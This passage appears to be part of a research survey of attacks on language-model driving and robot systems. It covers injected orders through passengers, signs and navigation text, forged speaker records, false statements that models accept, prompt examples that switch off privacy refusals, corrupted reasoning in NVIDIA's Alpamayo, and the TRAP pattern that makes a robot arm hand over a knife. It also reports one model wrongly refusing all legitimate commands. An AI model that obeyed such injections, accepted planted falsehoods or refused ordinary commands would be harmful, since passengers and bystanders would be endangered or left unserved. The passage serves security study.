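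Bystanders who can read a sign may still not recognise it as an attack, since a short order to proceed could look like a misplaced traffic sign and they may not know that a passing car could obey it. Burbano and colleagues tried other languages because fewer bystanders would understand them, although Chinese and Spanish speakers still would. They also suggest that an attacker could use a removable display and delete the message afterwards. Bystanders therefore protect better against a sign that stays up for weeks than against one that appears for a few minutes.

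Checking the model's output against a map or a set of traffic rules could stop some of these manoeuvres before the car carried them out. Chung, Burbano, Chang and their colleagues report no experiment in which such a check could overrule the model. Ling and colleagues' simulation results can't show the effect of a check either, because the scores are based on the words in the model's response. The closest test is a single example in which Burbano and colleagues left a real Stop sign in view. GPT-4o recommended stopping without the attack, but when the false sign was present it recommended turning left despite the real one.

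A separate rule against turning into a crossing with people on it would have blocked the left turn in the pedestrian example, because the model had identified the pedestrians. The rule would fail if another attack stopped the model from detecting them. Checking turns against a map would prevent one where there is no road, as at the cliff in Chang and colleagues' example, but would not stop the model from obeying an order to turn left at a junction where left turns are allowed.

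If the map always overrides signs, the car may ignore a temporary closure that the map does not show. Authenticating signs would not solve this either. Burbano and colleagues argue that authentication works when the people who may give instructions are known in advance, as in a household, but not on a public street, where a road worker may need to direct traffic with a handheld sign.

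## Attacks through the conversation with passengers

Passengers are often entitled to give a driving model orders, so a hostile instruction in the conversation is harder to recognise than one written on a false sign or a wall. The car might carry out a harmful or forged instruction, such as an order to run a red light. The model might also give a passenger false or dangerous advice, for example that a lane is clear when it isn't, or reveal private information, such as the number plate of a nearby car or details about a person on the pavement.

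### From the microphone to the prompt

Talk2Drive is an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) describe how it works. The speech recogniser Whisper turns the driver's words into text. A language model interprets the text using a prompt written for the situation, such as a highway or a car park. Software then converts the result into a command that operates the vehicle.

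Any speech the microphone picks up can enter the model's prompt, including speech from a child in the back seat or a recording played on a phone. The transcript alone doesn't show who spoke, so the car needs a separate way to identify the speaker.

Attackers can also use navigation software. In LMDrive's benchmark, the model receives written route instructions that change as the car advances, so an attacker who controlled their source could redirect the car without speaking to it. *RoboDriveVLM* (Liao, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also lists compromised cloud services and infotainment systems, forged user profiles, and hostile text in third-party apps. If an assistant reads incoming messages, for instance, anyone who can message the passenger can add text to the assistant's prompt.

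Liao and colleagues changed the prompt directly rather than breaking into one of these channels, so their results show what can happen once an attacker has access, but not how hard that access is to get.

The attacker's gain also depends on what the model controls. According to *DriveSafe* (2026), Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Tesla, Renault, General Motors and Volkswagen have introduced or are developing conversational assistants based on large models. An assistant that controls only the temperature can't steer the car, but it can still give bad advice.

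### Corrupted prompts and predicted paths

Liao and colleagues built the RoboDriveBench benchmark from 250 recorded nuScenes scenes with 5,689 frames. For each frame, a model predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. They then corrupt its prompt in five ways and measure how far the path moves from the recorded one.

Two of the corruptions imitate technical faults by scrambling characters or deleting words. A third adds a spoken-style order to the end of the prompt, chosen from more than 50 ranging from "Stop immediately" to orders to break traffic law. The fourth adds an overheard remark, such as a passenger wondering whether a speed limit sign said 60 or 80. Only the fifth represents a deliberate attack from outside. It inserts a fixed one-sentence instruction to ignore everything else and reply with a nonsense word.

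The table gives the average path error in metres, with the number of frames without a valid path in brackets.

| Prompt | DriveVLM | OpenEMMA | RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | RoboDriveVLM with LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Scrambled characters | 1.83 (19) | 1.08 (58) | 0.44 (0) | 0.42 (0) |
| Missing words | 0.80 (7) | 1.06 (51) | 1.92 (0) | 1.35 (0) |
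| Added order | 0.69 (5) | 1.08 (37) | 0.49 (1) | 0.43 (0) |
| Overheard remark | 0.71 (101) | 1.06 (2,919) | 0.48 (7) | 0.44 (0) |
| Nonsense injection | 0.92 (673) | 1.10 (2,490) | 0.44 (2,784) | 0.40 (2,916) |

Liao and colleagues rebuilt two existing designs, DriveVLM and OpenEMMA, on the same base model as their own RoboDriveVLM. They had no reference answers for some intermediate reasoning steps and did not train the models on those steps. The scores may therefore differ from those of the original systems.

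The nonsense injection left about half of the frames without a valid path for three of the four models. It barely changed the average error of both RoboDriveVLM versions, because the average leaves out invalid frames. Liao and colleagues correct for this with a second score:

MCL2 = (error with corruption / normal error) × (1 + invalid frames / all frames)

For RoboDriveVLM with all its sensors, the first factor is close to 1 and the second is 1 + 2,916/5,689, or 1.51, which gives the published score of 151%. The penalty for missing paths is mild because the second factor can never exceed 2. A model that produced no path in 99% of frames and normal paths in the rest would score 199%, better than DriveVLM's 264% with scrambled characters.

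The injection test measures only whether the model's output collapses. Software can reject a nonsense word as easily as the answer about fruit and a cat in the *ADVEDM* example. To control the car, an attacker would have to make the model produce a valid path to a place the attacker has chosen, and the benchmark doesn't test for that. A collapse is still a serious failure if the car can't continue safely without new paths.

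The added orders come closer to a test of control. Liao and colleagues conclude that most models withstood them, and the path errors support this, because a model that often obeyed orders to stop or turn would have produced paths several metres from the recorded ones. However, the collision rate rose from 0.18% to 0.28% for RoboDriveVLM with cameras only, and from 0.14% to 0.23% with all sensors. The second increase is roughly five frames out of 5,689, so it could be due to chance.

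Another possible explanation for the small path errors is that the models learned in training to ignore such remarks altogether. That would protect the car from a forged order, but would also make it ignore a passenger who shouts "stop" because a cyclist has fallen. The benchmark doesn't report how often the models followed orders that were safe and sensible.

Random faults sometimes did more damage than the added orders. Missing words more than quadrupled the path error of the camera-only RoboDriveVLM, and scrambled characters more than doubled DriveVLM's. Liao and colleagues suggest that DriveVLM's step-by-step reasoning accumulates errors. This explanation is incomplete at best, because OpenEMMA also reasons in steps and its error rose by only 0.13 metres.

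Another version of RoboDriveVLM, which adapts to corrupted inputs before the test, reduced the number of invalid frames under the injection from 2,916 to 32. But Liao and colleagues adapted it using 32 samples from the test data, and the injected sentence was always the same. The result doesn't show how the model would perform against injections with different wording.

### The same route with different instructions

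In a closed-loop test, a misunderstood instruction can take the car down the wrong road, where every later instruction is also wrong. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) measured this in the CARLA simulator with LMDrive and BEVDriver, a model with a similar design. The tests changed only the wording of the instructions and kept the route, weather, traffic density and random seed the same.

Hamid and colleagues changed the instructions in four ways, using fixed templates to generate eight variants of each kind for every route. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, and noise adds typing errors or unusual capitals. An ambiguous version leaves out details, so "make a left turn" might become "make a turn". A misleading version contradicts the route in the tone of an official override, such as an order to turn right instead of left. The table gives the average driving scores on LangAuto-Tiny, a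 set of short routes, and on the full benchmark.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full benchmark | BEVDriver, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.40 | 70.20 | 35.63 | 48.90 |
| Paraphrase | 55.46 | 61.22 | 40.75 | 43.31 |
| Noise | 56.03 | 69.67 | 45.07 | 42.78 |
| Ambiguous | 55.22 | 60.44 | 28.54 | 31.25 |
| Misleading | 36.76 | 37.70 | 31.24 | 34.65 |

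Misleading instructions roughly halved both scores on the short routes. Part of this loss probably comes from the unfamiliar wording rather than the false order. A harmless paraphrase lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points and a misleading instruction lowered it by 34, so the false order may account for a little over half of the loss. For BEVDriver, the losses were 9 and 33 points.

Misleading instructions mainly stopped the cars from completing their routes, without a comparable rise in collisions and traffic offences. On the short routes, LMDrive's route completion fell from 75% to 46%, while its infraction score fell only from 0.94 to 0.86. BEVDriver's completion fell from 81% to 43%, and its infraction score barely changed. On the full benchmark, BEVDriver's infraction score was better with every altered instruction, probably because a car that leaves its route early has less time to commit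 offences.

A low score under misleading instructions also doesn't prove that the car obeyed them, because a model loses points for completion whether it turns right as ordered or gets confused and drives off the route. Hamid and colleagues show examples in which the car appears to follow the false order but don't report how often this happened. A passenger might also have a good reason to change the route. The test counts any departure from the original route as a failure, so it can't show whether the model distinguishes a legitimate change from a forged one.

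The results on the full benchmark are less consistent. LMDrive's score rose by 9 points when the templates added typing errors to the instructions, but fell by 5 points when GPT-4o added them. Hamid and colleagues don't report the spread between repeated runs, so either change could be largely chance. They conclude from the increases that LMDrive is unstable under rewording. This is plausible, but repeated runs with the original instructions would show how much the score varies without rewording.

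On the short routes, GPT-4o's misleading instructions lowered BEVDriver's score by only 13 points, compared with 33 for the templates. They lowered LMDrive's score by 27 points, but GPT-4o's ambiguous instructions lowered it by 34. Vague instructions are therefore a serious problem even without an attacker, since passengers often say things like "turn up there".

### Commands that the car should not carry out

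Some newer tests examine whether a model can decide, before acting on a command, if the speaker is allowed to give it and if it is safe at that moment. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 202 such scenarios for *From Intent to Action*, each combining a command with the speaker's role, the state of the vehicle and the functions available. If a passenger asks to unlock the doors, the model should ask for confirmation when the car is parked but refuse at highway speed. If the driver asks to turn off lane assist at that speed, the model should leave the change to the driver's own controls.

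The model chooses among seven responses. It can carry out the command, refuse it, ask for clarification, ask for confirmation, hand over to manual controls, start an emergency response, or report that the function doesn't exist. In 161 scenarios, carrying out the command at once would be wrong.

| Model | Correct response | Wrongly carried out | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 of 161 | 17 of 41 |
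| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 of 161 | 1 of 41 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 of 161 | 2 of 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 of 161 | 0 of 41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 of 161 | 0 of 41 |

The three larger commercial models made few dangerous mistakes, but two errors in 161 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 4%, which would be too high for a system that receives commands all day. Afroze and colleagues conclude that separate software should check every command against the vehicle's state before the vehicle carries it out.

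The test always gives the model a correct transcript and correct details about who spoke, whether the system has confirmed the speaker's identity and whether the command might be a recording. An attacker would try to forge these details. If a forged record identified a stranger as the authenticated driver, even a model that followed the rules perfectly would carry out the stranger's command. The scores therefore show how well the models judge commands when this information is correct, but not how well they resist forgery.

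Making a model more cautious does not fully solve the problem. When Afroze and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B only general safety advice, it never wrongly carried out a command, but it refused all 41 commands that it should have carried out. Feakins and colleagues spoke 30 ordinary commands to each of four language models in Talk2Drive, and one model refused an instruction to stop, which is a more dangerous refusal. They also measured delays of many seconds with some of the more capable models, so the car could respond too late even when the model correctly understood an order to stop.

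A model's safety training is not a reliable defense either. In *Jailbreaking Large Vision Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Das, Jawad and colleagues (2025) got three general-purpose models to answer most of a set of harmful transport-related requests.

### False answers and private details

*AutoTrust* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the broadest test of what driving VLMs tell people, tested four driving models and two general-purpose ones on more than 18,000 questions about traffic scenes. Even without an attack, the models often answered wrongly. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o-mini was right 56% of the time, Dolphins 51%, and the other three driving models between 33% and 47%.

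Hua and colleagues then put a false statement before each question, worded like a passenger's hesitant remark. If two traffic lights were green, for example, the remark might be that only one seemed to be. In a separate test, they added an instruction to behave badly, such as a request to ignore the traffic light. The table gives the accuracy on CoVLA-mini, a set of 3,000 questions about driving scenes in Japan.

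| Model | Normal question | After a false statement | After a malicious instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.7% | 40.0% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 69.8% | 26.8% | 64.5% |
| Dolphins | 56.2% | 31.0% | 50.1% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 53.0% | 7.3% | 46.6% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 33.7% | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| EM-VLM4AD | 25.3% | 25.4% | 25.5% |

False statements did far more damage than malicious instructions, probably because a false statement gives the model a specific wrong answer to repeat, while an instruction to cause confusion does not. DriveLM-Agent's accuracy of 7% suggests that it accepted the false statement almost every time. An honest passenger who misread a sign could have the same effect as an attacker. Dolphins' ability to revise an answer after a correction, which Ma and colleagues present as an advantage, may come from the same tendency to accept what the user says.

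The effect was smaller on most of the other datasets. On questions from LingoQA, a British dataset, Dolphins even scored slightly better after false statements, at 65% compared with 62%.

A low score under attack is not always a sign of vulnerability, as the last two rows of the table show. EM-VLM4AD's accuracy hardly changed, because it answered few questions correctly even without the attack. Hua and colleagues describe it as the model most vulnerable to malicious instructions, citing its 21% accuracy on another dataset, but its accuracy there was 20% without the instructions.

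Some passengers may get false answers because of the language they speak. DriveLM-Agent answered 68% of one set of questions correctly in English, but 27% in Chinese and 23% in Hindi. Misspelled English barely changed its accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored between 75% and 78% in the four other languages tested.

To test privacy protection, Hua and colleagues asked the models to describe identifiable people in street scenes, including their ethnicity and likely income, while also telling them not to disclose personal information. GPT-4o-mini refused in 98% of cases, while DriveLM-Agent, Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD never refused. The smaller models often gave irrelevant answers, however, so they didn't always leak personal information when they failed to refuse. On questions about vehicle details, such as number plates, the general-purpose models did about as badly as the driving models.

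The refusals depended on what else was in the prompt. DriveLM-Agent refused every request to describe people after a single example of a refusal. DriveLM-Challenge normally refused 88% of these requests, but it refused none after a single example of a privacy leak. An attacker who can add text to the conversation might therefore stop these refusals without changing the model. The tests concern people, vehicles and places outside the car, so they don't show whether an assistant would reveal a passenger's home address or earlier journeys.

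*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) describes a competition for tools that automatically find questions to which an assistant based on a car's manual fails to pass on important safety information. For example, an assistant can correctly tell a driver which buttons activate adaptive cruise control but put the driver at risk by leaving out a warning.

### When the driver believes the answer

A false answer matters most when a person is supposed to supervise the car. A clear statement that the pedestrian has already crossed gives the driver a reason to wait, whereas gibberish would give them a reason to take over. Zhang and colleagues warn of this delay and put the average human reaction time at 2.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres in that time, and about 14 metres more for each further second the driver trusts the false answer.

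Asking a model whether it is sure may not help a driver judge whether its answer is right. Hua and colleagues asked this after each answer. About 49% of Dolphins' answers were wrong, and it confirmed roughly two-thirds of those (about 34% of all its answers). LLaVA-v1.6 confirmed nearly all of its wrong answers. DriveLM-Challenge almost never confirmed a wrong answer, but the published figures imply that it also doubted more than three-quarters of its correct ones.

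Zhang and colleagues based their argument about fluent language on DriveLM's automatic wording score, which was slightly higher under their attack than under PGD. They did not test it on drivers, so whether a driver would notice that difference is unknown. Hua, Liao, Hamid, Afroze and their colleagues also scored only the output of models or simulated cars, so their work can't show how long a person would believe a false answer.

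There is much less evidence on attacks through dialogue than on attacks on planning. Researchers have tested attacks on planning in simulators and on small vehicles with printed patches and signs. For dialogue, the main results come from multiple-choice questions put to models from 2024 and from written scenarios in which the transcript is always correct. Feakins and colleagues used a complete chain from microphone to vehicle command, but with honest speakers and no attacker. To test Zhang and colleagues' argument directly, researchers could give supervising drivers either fluent or garbled false explanations of the same dangerous manoeuvre and measure how quickly they take over.

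## Whether false reasoning changes the path driven

Some VLAs generate a sentence such as "slowing down for the pedestrian" before they output a path, and developers present it as the reason for the manoeuvre. An attack that makes this stated reasoning false might change how the car drives, or it might only mislead the passengers who read it. An attack might also change the path but leave a reassuring sentence in place, so that a supervising driver gets no warning.

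Researchers have studied these possibilities mostly on NVIDIA's Alpamayo. Papers call its first public version either Alpamayo 1 or Alpamayo R1. Alpamayo 1.5 received further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. This training was partly meant to make the reasoning and the path consistent.

### How the reasoning can reach the path

Alpamayo's language model has 36 layers. For every token, whether it represents part of an image, a word of the prompt, a past position of the car or a word of the reasoning, each layer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value. The path generator also has 36 layers, and Kim and colleagues describe how each one draws on the keys and values in the matching layer of the language model. It compares its own list of numbers, the query q, with every stored key kⱼ and mixes the values vⱼ. In slightly simplified notation:

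mix = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ, where wⱼ is proportional to exp(q · kⱼ)

A word of the reasoning has a large influence if its key matches the query well, and almost none otherwise. This design does not force the path generator to use the reasoning.

The reasoning is also a tiny part of what the model stores. Jeon and colleagues measured 454.3 MB of keys and values with 20 tokens of reasoning, and the path generator added 9.44 MB. If each of the 64 steps in the path adds one entry, an entry takes up about 0.15 MB, and the 20 reasoning tokens make up less than 1% of the roughly 3,080 entries the language model has stored.

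The order of the inputs also matters, because this type of language model calculates each entry only from what came before it. The camera images come first, followed by the system prompt, the car's past positions, the user prompt and the reasoning. False reasoning or a corrupted prompt therefore leaves the image entries unchanged, but noise in the camera image can alter every entry.

The path generator starts from random values, so the same reasoning can lead to different paths. Jeon and colleagues generated six paths per scene, first with separate reasoning for each path and then with one piece of reasoning for all six. The average error of the best path was 0.725 metres with separate reasoning and 0.743 metres with shared reasoning. The paths looked about as varied with shared reasoning as with separate reasoning, which suggests that most of the variety comes from the random start.

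Kim and colleagues estimated how much each component of the language model contributes to the reasoning and to the path. The two rankings of components largely agreed up to layer 21 and then diverged. In the late layers, the reasoning depended mainly on text, while the path also depended on the images and past motion. An attack might therefore disturb one output more than the other, although the study was about shrinking the model, not attacking it.

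### ReasonBreak: a prompt with typing errors

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted Alpamayo's text input by altering capitals, scrambling words and mistyping characters. They kept the text's meaning and the camera images the same. Their attacker can change the text and observe the output, but has no access to the model's weights.

They justify these changes by pointing out that speech recognition makes errors. However, the text they corrupted in their main tests is 29 tokens long, the same length as the model's default prompt, which passengers can't change. Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands, which an attacker could reach more easily. Corrupting these commands changed the path in 12% of cases and parts of the reasoning in 38 to 43%.

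For the open-loop test, Teymoorianfard and colleagues used 195 recorded samples and tried up to 100 corrupted prompts on each, stopping at the first success. A language model divided the reasoning into four parts and scored how much each differed from the reasoning produced with the clean prompt. An attack on the path counted as a success if the average error against the recorded drive increased by more than 1 metre.

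| What the attack changed | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The object that matters | 76.5% | 43.6% |
| Its relation to the car | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| The implied risk | 85.0% | 52.0% |
| The planned action | 83.2% | 42.9% |
| The reasoning overall | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Length of the reasoning at least doubled | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| No reasoning at all | 4.7% | 8.8% |
| The path | 33.6% | 11.5% |

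The reasoning changed far more often than the path, but the two rates use different thresholds for what counts as a change, so the gap between them doesn't measure how independent the path is of the reasoning.

Attacks that changed the content of the reasoning hardly affected collisions. In the scenes where they succeeded, the share of paths with a collision fell by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points for Alpamayo 1 and rose by 0 to 1.4 points for Alpamayo 1.5. For Alpamayo 1.5, the share rose more when an attack at least doubled the length of the reasoning (5.1 points) or removed it entirely (5.8 points). These two attacks succeeded in about 20 and 17 scenes respectively, so each increase amounts to roughly one collision. For Alpamayo 1, the share fell by 2.4 points with longer reasoning and rose by 2.2 points with no reasoning.

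Successful attacks on the path raised the share of paths with a collision by 5.8 points to 15.6% for Alpamayo 1, and from zero to 10.7% for Alpamayo 1.5. These figures cover only the scenes where the path became at least a metre worse, about 66 for Alpamayo 1 and 22 for Alpamayo 1.5, so the increases amount to roughly four and two extra collisions. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the model harder to attack but more dangerous when an attack succeeds, but a difference of a few scenes is weak evidence for that.

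The closed-loop test used 50 clips in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator, with one random corruption at each step and no search for the most harmful one. An attack on the path counted as successful if, for at least four steps in a row, the car was more than half a metre further from the recorded route than in the clean run. Attacks succeeded in 72% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 48% for Alpamayo 1.5. With a threshold of 3 metres, the rates were 32% and 20%.

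Attacks on the path succeeded more often in closed loop than in open loop, partly because the threshold was lower and partly because small errors accumulate as the car moves. With a 1-metre threshold, the closed-loop success rates were still 58% and 34%.

In the main closed-loop results, attacks on the reasoning succeeded 48 to 62% of the time against Alpamayo 1 and 40 to 44% against Alpamayo 1.5. A more detailed table in the same paper gives 78 to 90% and 76 to 82% under what appear to be the same settings, so the exact rates are uncertain. Successful attacks added three or four collisions for Alpamayo 1. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with a clean prompt, and some corruptions made it do so less often.

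Malicious prompts without typing errors had less effect than harmless prompts with them. Teymoorianfard and colleagues wrote ten kinds of malicious prompt, some obvious and some plausible. Without typing errors, these prompts gave an average path error of 0.84 to 0.88 metres, compared with 0.93 metres for the neutral prompt, and the reasoning changed little. With typing errors added, attacks on the path succeeded about equally often with malicious prompts (35%) and neutral ones (34%).

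The model may have resisted the malicious content, or it may have learned to ignore the prompt's content because the prompt normally stays the same. In the second case, typing errors could do damage just by being unfamiliar. This would also explain why even a simple input normaliser that corrects spelling before the text reaches the model helps considerably.

### One success in a hundred attempts

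The open-loop rates count a scene as a success if any of up to 100 corrupted prompts works. This method, known as best-of-N, can turn a rare event into a high success rate. If each independent attempt has a probability p of success, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a search with 40 attempts succeeds about 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), and one with 100 attempts succeeds more than 99% of the time.

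The same calculation applies without an attack, because Alpamayo chooses the words of its reasoning partly at random. If the reasoning changed enough to count as a success in 5% of reruns with the clean prompt, there would be about an 87% chance of at least one success in 40 reruns. The right control is to run the clean prompt as many times as the corrupted ones, with different random choices each time, and apply the same test. Teymoorianfard and colleagues compare every attempt with a single clean output and report no such control, so it's unclear how much of the 76 to 89% success rate for Alpamayo 1 comes from the typing errors.

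The reasoning must change easily in some scenes and hardly ever in others, because successful searches took only 9.4 attempts on average. If all scenes were equally vulnerable, the overall success rate of 83.6% would imply a chance of about 1.8% per attempt, and successful searches would take about 36 attempts. One would expect such differences if some scenes have two almost equally good explanations.

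Teymoorianfard and colleagues present the open-loop rates as an upper bound, because an attacker couldn't try 100 prompts for every frame of a moving car. Their closed-loop test avoids this search, but chance can affect its results too. They subtract the deviation in one clean run from the deviation in one corrupted run, and two clean runs could also drift half a metre apart somewhere along the route. They don't report how often clean runs differ by that much.

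### Longer reasoning and later paths

An attack that lengthens the reasoning can be dangerous even if the text remains true, because the path generator has to wait for the reasoning to finish. Jeon and colleagues found that Alpamayo normally writes 11 to 20 tokens and produces about ten a second on a small NVIDIA workstation. Going from 20 tokens to 40 would add about two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 27 metres. At the default limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning would take 25 seconds. A faster chip would shorten these delays, but Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found that the delay grows in proportion to the length.

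In ReasonBreak, the attack at least doubled the length of the reasoning in 25% of scenes for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5. The open-loop collision figures are calculated as if the path had arrived on time, despite the delay from longer reasoning. In the closed-loop test, where a 25% increase in length counted as success, the attack succeeded in 8% of clips for Alpamayo 1 and 20% for Alpamayo 1.5. No corruption suppressed the reasoning completely in that test.

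### Strong and weak correlations

Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in the reasoning and changes in the path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) seem to have found the opposite. They altered the camera images of 1,996 recorded scenes with noise, fog or a change of brightness, then compared Alpamayo 1's outputs for the altered and clean images. The path moved by 21.82 metres on average when the reasoning changed, and by 4.13 metres when it stayed the same.

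These figures combine the differences at all 64 points of the path by adding the squares and taking the square root, so 21.82 metres is not how far the car was off course. Dividing by √64, or 8, gives a typical distance of about 2.7 metres when the reasoning changed and 0.5 metres when it did not. Even under the heaviest noise, the average error against the recorded drive increased only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, which would be impossible if the paths had typically moved by 20 metres. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation of 5 metres as enough to take the car several lane widths out of its lane at highway speeds, but the same calculation gives a typical distance of about 0.6 metres.

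The strongest correlation in *Lost in Fog* between changes in the sentence and changes in the path, 0.99, is calculated from averages for eight kinds of image corruption. Heavier noise changes more sentences and moves more paths, so the averages would rise together even if the sentence had no influence on the path. Across individual scenes, the correlation was 0.53. Within a single kind of corruption, it ranged from 0.38 for the heaviest noise to 0.64 for light fog. Severity can't explain the correlations within a single kind, but difficult scenes still could. At a junction where stopping and continuing are almost equally plausible, a little noise may change both the sentence and the path. Ruling this out would require comparing the eight corrupted versions of each scene with one another, and *Lost in Fog* doesn't report that comparison.

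The way the software draws random numbers might also have strengthened the link between the reasoning and the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random numbers before each run, but they don't describe a second reset between the reasoning and the path. If the random numbers for both come from one sequence, longer or shorter reasoning gives the path generator a different random start. The path would then change along with the reasoning even if the path generator didn't use the reasoning at all.

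The two studies also differ in how they disturb the model and measure the result. Noise in the images can affect the reasoning and the path separately, while a corrupted prompt leaves the image entries intact. Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured whether the path became worse, while Priyadershi and Frtunikj measured whether it moved, even if the new path was equally good. In dark images, 39% of the sentences changed but the average error rose by only 0.05 metres. The link in *Lost in Fog* might also look much weaker if it were judged by error instead of movement.

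*Lost in Fog* shows that the path can change while the reasoning text stays the same. Under the heaviest noise, the path moved by more than the 5-metre threshold in 70.6% of scenes. The reasoning was word-for-word identical in over a third of those, or about a quarter of all scenes. Many of these shifts would be too small to cause a crash, and nobody in either study tried to compute an attack that moves the path as far as possible while preserving the text.

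### Editing the reasoning directly

Researchers can test the text's influence more directly by replacing only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with both Alpamayo versions and two other VLAs, AutoVLA and ORION. AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then its path as one sequence of tokens, while ORION condenses its answers to several questions into a signal for a separate path generator.

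They changed the decision in the text, for instance from moving left to moving right, or inserted a decision from another scene. They then measured how far the path moved and subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase, to exclude the effect of rewording alone. The table gives the average movement in metres. ORION's figures come from a different dataset.

| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
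|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning removed | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Decision rewritten | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Decision negated | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Decision from another scene | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Camera images blanked | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

Alpamayo 1.5 is the only model that responded clearly to all three false decisions. Rewriting the decision moved its path 19% as much as blanking the cameras did, which Manalu and colleagues interpret as a weak link between its reasoning and its path. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, and rewriting the decision still moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on average. That is more than half the width of a typical lane, if the movement is sideways. AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to a false decision.

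In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they inserted false text at every step of a closed-loop test. On an empty road in the CARLA simulator, text about a nonexistent car made Alpamayo 1.5 brake, and after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did without the text. Text about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres. When inserted at a single step, the text about the car shortened the predicted path over the next two seconds by only 0.39 metres, so most of the effect came from repetition.

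An instruction to accelerate had no clear effect on the same road. But on another route, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck because its own reasoning contained imaginary obstacles. When the instruction to accelerate was inserted, it reached the end in every trial. Nguyen and colleagues caution that their results are probably upper bounds, because neither Alpamayo version was trained on CARLA's artificial images and the models may therefore have relied more on the text. When the researchers put real obstacles on the road and inserted text claiming it was clear, the text's influence depended on how visible the obstacle was.

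The effects at single steps were three to five times weaker for Alpamayo 1 than for Alpamayo 1.5. ORION also braked when given text that had accompanied braking before, but it braked just as much when the words were shuffled. Repeating one word from its usual scene descriptions had almost twice the effect. An attacker could therefore influence ORION's path through its text, but not through false statements in that text.

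By contrast, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning has no measurable influence on its path, whether or not the model also receives images and past motion. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since removing the text had almost no effect in Manalu and colleagues' test either, although false text did have an effect. But *CausalDriveBench* also inserted false reasoning, such as an emergency or a turn, so the method can't be the whole explanation. Its use of real street images from nuScenes may account for some of the difference from the CARLA results.

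In the training experiments in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), removing the reasoning barely changed the models' planning scores, while removing past motion and navigation information lowered them considerably. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a cause of the plan. *Lost in Fog* found a modest benefit from reasoning in Alpamayo 1, whose average path error rose from 2.01 to 2.31 metres when Priyadershi and Frtunikj suppressed the text. Neither result shows how a specific false sentence in the reasoning would affect the path.

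### When the words match the path

Agreement between the reasoning and the path doesn't prove that one causes the other. In 187 of the 202 DriveLM scenes where AutoVLA's reasoning mentioned a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side, but changing the decision in the text barely moved the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which may determine both outputs. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that text and speed agreed best in ORION, the model that responded equally to shuffled and unshuffled text.

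Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo 1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. This measure may undercount matches, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further right. Even so, a passenger can't rely on the stated direction. A mismatch also doesn't necessarily mean an attack, which complicates runtime monitors that compare the words with the path, such as those in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026).

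Manalu and colleagues also removed objects from the camera images, much as *ADVEDM* does, but with visible edits instead of hidden noise. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to move right around a stopped truck. After the edit, its stated plan was to move left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed almost the same.

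### TRAP: written reasoning in robot arms

The most direct attack on written reasoning comes from robotics. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern that can be printed on, for example, a tablecloth, and that makes a robot arm hand someone a knife when they asked for an apple, without changing their instruction. Using the model's weights, the attacker adjusts the pattern until the model produces both the false reasoning and the movement the attacker wants. Huang and colleagues attacked three models and also tested the pattern printed on paper.

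Before the attack was built, three models were given the reasoning for one task and the instruction for another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning 94.2% of the time and never completed the one in the instruction. In the other two models, MolmoAct and InstructVLA, the reasoning and the instruction had roughly equal influence.

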